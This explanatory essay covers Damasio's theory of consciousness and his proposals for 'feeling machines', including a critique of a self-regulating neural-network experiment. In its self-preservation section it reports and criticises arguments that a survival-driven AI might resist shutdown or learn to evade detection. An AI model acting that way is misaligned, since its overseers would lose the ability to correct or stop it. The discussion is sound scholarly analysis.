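One such patient is enough to refute the claim that nobody can feel without an insula. Damasio and colleagues also suggested that feelings arise first below the cortex, and that the cortex then repeats them and connects them to decisions and imagination. The case doesn't establish this, because the patient still had other cortex that receives signals from the body. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* points out that the case disproves only the version of the cortical theory that depends on the insula.

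Two further studies narrowed the options. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, described a patient who remained self-aware despite losing much of his insula, as well as much of the anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. Small patches of his insula survived, and scientists disagreed about whether they mattered. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, found that pain could remain unpleasant after damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala.

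The insula probably still contributes to some feelings. *Lesions involving the insula are associated with reduced appetite and weight loss* (2026) includes the case of a woman in her early thirties who lost her appetite almost immediately after a stroke and found that food tasted different. Her stroke had also damaged the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures, so the insula may not be the whole explanation. But hunger is one of the feelings on which Damasio's theory depends, and damage that included cortex seems to have weakened this woman's hunger.

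Supporters of the brainstem theory also cite animals that still behave emotionally after surgeons remove the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. By Damasio's definitions, this behavior is evidence of emotion. It makes feeling more plausible, but nobody can observe feeling directly.

### Patients with brainstem damage

In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio said he had become more confident in his theory after he and his colleagues studied many patients who had completely lost consciousness, all of whom had brainstem damage. He accepted that very large lesions of the cortex also impair consciousness, but said that brainstem damage eradicates it "once and forever".

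His earlier work with the neurologist Josef Parvizi makes the claim more precise. Damage to the front of the brainstem can leave people "locked in", almost completely paralysed but conscious, while damage to the back can put them in a coma. The back contains the periaqueductal gray and the parabrachial nucleus, two groups of cells that receive signals from the body and help regulate it. This is a good use of the lesion method because both sets of patients have severe injuries to the same small structure, but only one set loses consciousness.

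However, the comparison shows that consciousness depends on the back of the brainstem, not that it arises there. The same region contains cells that keep the rest of the brain awake. If those cells die, the cortex may stop working normally, and the patient would fall into a coma even if the cortex were the source of consciousness. Better evidence would come from patients who had lost only the cells that map the body and were still awake. Damasio's theory predicts that they would have no experience that belonged to them. But the two kinds of cell lie so close together that a stroke is unlikely to destroy one and spare the other.

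Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports that two other neuroscientists make a different argument for the brainstem. Electrical stimulation of the cortex gives some people sensations of light or sound, but very rarely pain. This fits Damasio's view that pain begins below the cortex. But seeing a light is also an experience, and in these people it began with stimulation of the cortex.

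### The disagreement with Francis Crick

Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson and later studied consciousness, was a close friend of Damasio's but disagreed with him about where consciousness comes from. Damasio told Nautilus that Crick kept insisting consciousness was the most distinguished human capability and must therefore come from the most distinguished part of biology, the cerebral cortex. Damasio answered that something refined can develop from something humble, so thinking can develop from hunger and thirst.

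This is a good answer to the argument as Damasio remembers it. But Crick also had scientific reasons for looking to the cortex. He worked mainly on visual consciousness, and much of the relevant evidence came from experiments on the visual system. Damasio's reply doesn't address that evidence.

They also disagreed about whether neurons are enough. In the 2018 interview with Nautilus, Damasio said that Crick considered thoughts and feelings to be "nothing but your neurons". Damasio replied that neurons alone cannot produce feelings, because the nervous system is always interacting with the rest of the body. This is harder to defend given his earlier theory of the "as-if body loop", in which the brain simulates a bodily change that has not happened. If people can feel the simulated change, then neurons can produce at least some feelings without a matching change in the body.

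### Culture and homeostasis

In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), Damasio extended the argument back to the first cells and forward to human institutions. Single-celled organisms regulated themselves, and even behaved socially, long before nervous systems existed. Animals with nervous systems could also feel how that regulation was going. In *Antonio Damasio, Feeling, and the Evolution of Consciousness*, the novelist Siri Hustvedt (2018) summarised his definition of feeling as "the mental expression of homeostasis". She pointed out that he did not explain consciousness or culture by adding something only humans have, such as language or logic.

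Damasio now claimed that feelings drove people to create cultures. Pain gave people a reason to develop medicine, grief gave them a reason to develop religious consolation, and they kept the practices that helped. In the earlier books Damasio had described how feeling guided one person's choices. He now used it to help explain science, art and systems of morality.

Suffering plausibly motivated much of this, but the claim that institutions themselves perform homeostasis is harder to defend. A body dies outside a certain temperature range, but a market or a church has no obvious equivalent, and a practice that relieves one group's suffering can increase another's. When a Nautilus interviewer asked in 2026 why religion, politics and markets so often seem to do the opposite of regulating, Damasio replied that people interpret behaviour differently according to their maturity and experience.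 His answer does not explain how to tell whether an institution is regulating a society or harming it.

### Homeostatic feelings as the source of consciousness

Damasio wrote *Feeling & Knowing* (2021) after his editor asked for a very short book on consciousness. He separated sensing from feeling in the book, and Damasio and Damasio (2024) explained the difference in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*. A bacterium detects a chemical and responds, but without a nervous system it cannot form an image of its own condition, so it does not know that it has responded. An animal with a nervous system can form such images, and the first conscious images were homeostatic feelings. The Damasios therefore reject the view of Arthur Reber and František Baluška that every cell can be conscious.

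In his review *Is It Possible to Explain How Consciousness Works?* (2021), Jim Holt judged that Damasio had narrowed the gap between body and mind without dispelling the mystery. Emily Cataneo, who reviewed the book for Undark, liked its almost literary style but wanted more real-life examples. She also noted that the argument seemed circular, because it says that feelings get their power from a conscious mind and that people are conscious because they have feelings. Damasio can avoid the circle by saying that homeostatic feelings are conscious from the start, but then he has to explain what makes them conscious.

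He attempts this in *Natural Intelligence and the Logic of Consciousness*. The Spanish translation, *Inteligencia natural y la lógica de la consciencia* (Ediciones Destino, 2025), came out first, on 12 November 2025, and the US edition followed on 15 September 2026. The German magazine Spektrum found the book dense and well founded but doubted that every lay reader could follow it. Cooperman (2026), in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, was more enthusiastic and accepted the book's main argument.

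*The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. The process begins in the viscera, the organs inside the trunk, where nerve endings respond to stretching, chemicals, temperature and injury. Many of the signals from these endings travel along the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. About 80% of the nerve's fibres carry signals toward the brain.

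Most of these fibres lack myelin, the fatty insulation that lets other nerve fibres send fast, separate pulses. They therefore conduct slowly and are exposed to chemicals from the surrounding tissue, which can strengthen or weaken a signal by degrees as it travels. Fibres packed closely together may also affect one another through their electric fields. Singer and Damasio see the result as a continuous mixture of neural and bodily activity, which they call "comingling".

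The signals reach the nucleus tractus solitarius, a group of cells in the lowest part of the brainstem, which assembles them into a map of the viscera. Signals from the body also arrive through the spinal cord and the blood. A barrier keeps many substances in the blood out of most of the brain, but a few areas connected to this system lack it. One of these areas detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. The insula maps the viscera again only later.

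According to Damasio, this activity produces homeostatic feelings, which "unequivocally point to an owner", as he puts it in a passage Cooperman quotes. A woman's hunger, unlike a cup that anyone in the room can see, comes from her own body and matters to her survival. When her brain combines the hunger with the sight of food, the food appears from her point of view. Damasio now traces the origin of the self to the feeling of the body itself, whereas in 1999 he derived the core self from an object's effect on the body.

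Parts of this mechanism are well established, including the anatomy of the vagus nerve, but others are proposals. Singer and Damasio acknowledge that few studies have identified the chemicals involved and that nobody has confirmed that electric fields play this role in interoception. The larger difficulty is that the same pathway also carries signals nobody feels. The vagus nerve and the nucleus tractus solitarius help control blood pressure from moment to moment, and people are rarely aware of it. So bodily signals, slow fibres and a map in the brainstem are not enough to produce a feeling, and Singer and Damasio need to identify what else is required.

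Singer and Damasio argue that hunger could not guide an animal's behaviour in the same way if the animal were not conscious of it. A reflex can adjust blood pressure, but a hungry animal has to decide where to look for food and what risks to take. This is a good reason for information about the body to reach the systems that make decisions, but it doesn't explain why the information has to feel like anything. That is the part of Block's objection that Damasio had not answered in 2010.

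Other scientists have taken up the theory. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) uses it in a model of how consciousness begins below the cortex, and adds the periaqueductal gray to the places where neural and bodily signals mix. The theory also makes it likely that many animals are conscious. Damasio told Nautilus that all mammals, birds and fish are conscious, and probably most reptiles, and that the simplest conscious creature would need only a nervous system inside a body. Cooperman takes this to include bumblebees. But a bumblebee has no vagus nerve and no brainstem. If it is conscious, the structures Damasio has studied in people are only one way of producing consciousness, and he would have to explain what a bee's nervous system has in common with them.

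## How Damasio came to write about artificial intelligence

In 2019, Damasio proposed that engineers could give a robot some equivalent of feeling, even though a robot is not alive and has no vagus nerve or brainstem. He came to the idea through his earlier interests in how the brain combines information from different senses and how living bodies keep themselves alive.

### From memory to machines

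In 1989 Damasio published two papers on how the brain puts a memory together. Someone who remembers a dog may recall its shape, its bark and the feel of its fur, but different parts of the cortex handle sight, sound and touch, and no single area stores the whole memory. Damasio proposed that "convergence zones" in the brain record which patterns of activity occurred together in the sensory areas, without storing a picture of the dog, and can set those patterns off again at the same time. This would explain why hearing a bark can bring back the look of the dog.

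Kingson Man, who finished his doctorate in neuroscience at USC in 2014, worked with Damasio on brain-imaging studies of this convergence. In 2012 they and two colleagues described a region of cortex that represents an object the same way whether a person sees it or hears it. A robot would need a similar ability to connect the sight of a sharp edge with the damage the edge could do. Man and Damasio turned to robots in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), which cites the 1989 papers and the imaging work alongside research on artificial networks that combine the senses.

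Damasio's other interest led him to criticise AI before he tried to improve it. In 2018, the year of *The Strange Order of Things*, he told Nautilus that describing the brain as a computer worked well for language and reasoning, which was why AI had succeeded at chess and Go, but worked badly for feeling. He said that reasoning relies on signals between neurons that researchers can describe as zeros and ones, while regulating the body relies more on chemical and other messages that vary by degrees. USC's *Human intelligence can’t be transferred to machines* quotes an interview about the book in which he described these as two "registers" of the mind and said that the one for feeling "does not lend itself easily to a computational account".

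This argument counts against mind uploading, the idea that a person could survive as a computer copy of his brain. A copy of every connection between his neurons would leave out the rest of his body, and Damasio holds that nervous systems do not make minds by themselves. The argument is weaker against a copy that also simulated the hormones, the blood and the gut, because these may be hard to compute but not impossible. The article's editors went further than Damasio, writing that human intelligence "by definition" can't be transferred to machines.

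That article came from the WorldPost, a partnership between the *Washington Post* and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen. Grants to Damasio from the Berggruen Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the 2019 paper. The interview and the Berggruen grant do not mean that he has a post at the institute.

### The proposal for feeling machines

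Damasio had also complained to *Nautilus* that people make computers from durable materials that are not vulnerable the way a living cell is. A year later, he and Man proposed building deliberately vulnerable machines. They presented an early version of the paper, *Homeostatically Motivated Intelligence for Feeling Machines*, at a Stanford symposium on conscious AI in March 2019, and later published the full paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

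Man and Damasio began with a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals these were. Programmers give a chess program the goal of winning, and the program is no worse off when it loses. An animal needs food and warmth whether or not anyone tells it to find them. They argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should likewise have a "meta-goal" of preserving itself, from which its other goals would follow. In animals with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help to regulate behaviour. So a machine that had to look after a vulnerable body might come to care about what it did.

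They also expected such a machine to be more useful. Nobody can write a rule for every hazard in a collapsed building, but a robot that registered damage to itself might learn to keep away from hot pipes. "Basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed," they wrote (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020).

The proposal requires that the robot's ability to function depend on meeting its needs. A number labelled "energy" in a program does not qualify if the program runs equally well when the number falls to zero. Designers would still choose the robot's body and what could damage it, so it is not obvious that the robot's goals would be its own, although people don't choose to need water either.

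Soft materials make it easier to build a robot whose body has something to regulate. A steel arm may show little sign of damage before it breaks, but a soft skin stretches, dents and tears gradually, and sensors inside it can register the change while the robot still has time to respond. Man and Damasio cited electronic skins that locate damage and materials that repair themselves. A robot without soft parts can still have something to regulate, such as a battery that gradually runs down, but a soft skin can provide much more detailed information about the robot's condition and what is touching it.

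Damasio made the same case in a lecture, summarised in HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*, where he recommended giving soft robots interoception. USC applied for a US patent on the idea in 2021, naming him and Man as inventors, and received it in October 2024. *Machines with feeling analogues* (Damasio and Man, 2024) describes a soft housing with sensors and a neural network that takes in data about the housing and its surroundings. The patent protects this design but is not evidence that a machine built this way would feel anything.

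In the summary of their 2019 paper, Man and Damasio wrote that "under certain conditions" a machine with a process resembling homeostasis might acquire a source of motivation akin to feeling. Self-regulation alone would not be enough. One of the paper's illustrations was the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. It could restore its own stability after a disturbance, but few people would say that it felt anything. Later in the summary, Man and Damasio wrote more confidently that their machines "would" exhibit equivalents of feeling, work better across a range of environments and help scientists study consciousness. The claim that the machines would work better was the easiest to test.

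### A network that changes its own learning rate

Man, Damasio and Neven tested a version of the idea in software in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Hartmut Neven worked at Google, and Google and the US National Science Foundation funded Man and Damasio. The researchers made a network's learning rate vulnerable, in place of a robot's soft body. The learning rate sets how much a network changes after each example. If it is too low, the network is slow to revise what it learned earlier, and if it is too high, the network changes too much after each new example.

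The network had to identify handwritten digits. Reading a digit from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, and reading one from 0 to 4 could lower it. The researchers compared it to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs a drink now and then to stay at the right level of alertness. Their pseudocode, an outline of the program, works like this:

1. The network reads an image, for instance as an 8.
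2. Because 8 belongs to the upper group, the program considers raising the learning rate. The rate starts at 0.005 and each step is a tenth of that, so the new rate would be 0.0055.
3. The program tries out both rates on recent examples, up to 100 of them in the suggested settings. For each rate, it trains a simulated version of the network on these examples once and measures how accurately it classifies them.
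4. If the new rate gives better accuracy, the network adopts it. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

The program makes this choice at regular intervals, such as every 100 images, and trains the network on every image.

The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 now counted as a "nine" and every picture of a 9 as a "zero". Engineers call this *concept shift*. The probability *P*(*y* | *x*) of a label *y* given an image *x* changes, while the mix of images *P*(*x*) stays the same. A shopping site faces something similar when the same customers suddenly want different things.

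Man and colleagues compared their self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random. They ran 20 replicates and repeated the tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network did slightly worse. It stayed close behind up to about 10 label swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept learning.

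In another test, the researchers alternated calm periods with periods of rapid swapping. The self-regulating network had the best average accuracy. It raised its learning rate quickly when the swapping began but hardly lowered it afterwards, which probably explains why it did relatively poorly in some of the later calm periods.

Man and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only two datasets of small, simple images, and that the network saw the same images repeatedly. They also had not compared it with standard optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the size of a network's changes during training. They argued that methods that build on past changes can go wrong when the right answers keep changing, but only a comparison could show how much such methods would struggle. They could also have tested a network with a higher constant learning rate. All the networks started at 0.005, which may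 have been too low for the constant one to handle rapid swapping, and a higher rate might have fixed much of the problem.

### Whether a misread digit harms the network

According to Man and colleagues, the network was "vulnerable to its own mistakes", because if it misread a digit it could also mispredict the digit's effect. Their pseudocode doesn't work that way, because the program goes by what the network read. A 3 is supposed to lower the learning rate, but if the network mistakes it for an 8, the program tests a rise and, if the test goes well, makes that rise. The network gets exactly the change it tested, even though it misread the digit.

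Misreading can still affect the network indirectly, because it determines which change the network tries. A network that read every image as a low digit could never raise its rate. The test can also mislead, since a rate that suits the last 100 images may not suit the next 100. The researchers described a different danger. Unless the program they ran differed from the pseudocode, the network succeeded mainly because it tested each change before accepting it, and the digits' supposed effects on it may have contributed nothing.

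Comparison with the random-learning-rate network can't settle this, because that network changed its rate without any such test. A better control would use a coin toss to choose whether to raise or lower the rate, then test the change as before. If it did equally well, the advantage would have nothing to do with needing the digits. To make misreading dangerous, the researchers could let the true digit determine the change, regardless of the network's prediction.

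The experiment also did not give the network goals of its own. The network kept whichever rate made it more accurate on labels that the researchers supplied, so the researchers had still set its goal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Man and colleagues said their method differed because its object was "simply to keep playing the game". But the pseudocode has no step that ends the game if the network performs badly.

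The result is evidence that a network can adapt by adjusting its own learning rate, but not that it has feelings in Damasio's sense. This network had no body, and it didn't receive its learning rate as an input, so it had no information about the state it was supposed to regulate. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes a related proposal that would fill this gap. Its developers, who include the neuroscientist Karl Friston, give an agent explicit internal states to use when it learns and makes decisions. That might well make an agent more adaptable, but would still leave open whether the agent felt anything.

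### Self-preservation and empathy

A machine that tries to preserve itself may not let people turn it off. Man and Damasio knew of this worry and cited Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The basic AI drives*. Omohundro argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, because a machine that has been destroyed can't achieve anything. A delivery robot, for example, would need to survive only to deliver its parcels, and it might not resist being switched off once it had finished. Man and Damasio proposed making survival itself the basic goal, which a machine could never complete.

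They replied that a robot with feelings would not be dangerous as long as it could also "know about the feelings of others". They suggested two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) found this optimistic, with good reason, since con men often know very well what their victims feel and use it.

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which Damasio and Man co-wrote, argued that existing artificial empathy only recognises or imitates feelings and so encourages sociopathic behaviour. It called for AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (January 2026) quoted Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

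This is a better reply, because such a machine would have a reason to care. But it would still have to weigh other people's interests against its own survival, and people with normal empathy sometimes harm others to save themselves. The machine could also be wrong about what was good for someone. And if another person's distress hurt the machine, it could get relief either by helping him or by blocking out his distress. Nobody has built a machine with this kind of empathy, so the claim that it would prevent harm is untested.

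Another problem with the proposal is where the machine's values come from. Crable describes a design in which programmers pick variables to represent an AI's "health", which bad actions upset and good actions stabilise. People therefore decide what counts as good, and the machine's health works much like an ordinary reward. This is very different from the 2019 hope that a machine would discover its own values. But if it did, nobody could be sure that it would value human life. Crable also warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could teach it to evade detection, and a machine built to value its survival would have even more reason to do so.

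A lack of feeling is also a doubtful explanation for why present systems misbehave. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who studies the problem at USC, told Crable that a language model given the wrong capital for Germany began to make racist remarks and talk about killing people. On Damasio's view, the model had no feelings when it was behaving acceptably either, so their absence can't by itself explain the change.

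If the proposal worked, it would also create a moral problem. SelfAwarePatterns objected that people might be making "a race of slaves" by building survival machines and forcing them to serve. A machine that could really feel good could presumably also suffer, and its owners would have to consider its interests before damaging it or switching it off.

Although Damasio was concerned about harmful AI, he did not discuss how governments should regulate it or whether it could cause a catastrophe for humanity in his interviews with Nautilus or his remarks to Crable. He came closest in the 2023 paper, where Christov-Moore and colleagues wrote of preventing "harmful and irreversible decisions" by making machines empathic. The WorldPost article mentioned Elon Musk's warning that AI could turn against its creators, but its editors added that.

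### Damasio's view of machine consciousness in 2026

Damasio does not think today's chatbots feel anything. Cooperman quotes him as saying that large language models such as ChatGPT "have no body, and so no possibility of such feelings". In his view, artificial minds have no life to worry about and therefore "nothing to lose". He would not rule out that something might develop that "gives a machine a sense of itself", but he said its consciousness would not be like a person's. Shermer (2026) reports the same view in *Why Consciousness Needs a Body*.

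A machine with nothing to lose can still act to protect itself. Omohundro's argument requires only that the machine has a goal and can work out that being shut down would keep it from reaching that goal. Damasio's remark is about what machines feel, so it gives no assurance about what they will do.

An interviewer for Nautilus asked Damasio whether a body could make an AI vulnerable enough to be conscious. "Yes, it could develop consciousness, but not like our consciousness," he answered. He said a person could destroy a robot with an axe, but the robot does not grow, age and die, and its on and off switches always work the same way. When the interviewer asked whether engineers could program a robot to decay, he said they could, but that nobody knows enough about robots.

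These answers leave it unclear what he thinks is missing. If a robot only needs to be vulnerable, engineers could in principle build one that wears out and can't be restarted, but that wouldn't be enough if it has to be alive. His theory also makes a different kind of consciousness hard to explain. If consciousness comes from homeostatic feelings, a conscious robot would presumably need some equivalent of hunger or pain, and Damasio has not explained in what ways that equivalent would have to resemble them.

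Other theorists think the right kind of information processing is enough for experience, with or without a body. In one argument for this view, a surgeon replaces a man's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The man would go on talking and behaving as before, and it is hard to say which chip would end his experience. Damasio could reply that chips that copied only the signals between neurons would leave out the chemical exchange between nerves and body. But the surgeon could replace that too, with parts that had the same effects. To still resist the argument, Damasio would have to hold that living tissue matters for some reason other than its effects.

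The British neuroscientist Anil Seth shares much of Damasio's view. In a conversation between the two, published in Nautilus as *What’s So Hard About Understanding Consciousness?* (2022), Seth agreed that consciousness is grounded in the need of living things to stay alive, but he disagreed about prediction. In Seth's theory, the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals it receives from the world and the body, and these guesses make up what a person experiences. Damasio answered that someone whose brain had access to information from inside the body would be conscious "prediction or no prediction".

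Their disagreement affects what each would look for in a machine. Computers can already make predictions and correct them, so if consciousness required only prediction, a machine without a body might be conscious. Seth did not draw that conclusion, because he also ties experience to the living body. He asked whether this means only living things can be conscious, a position known as biological naturalism, and left the question open.
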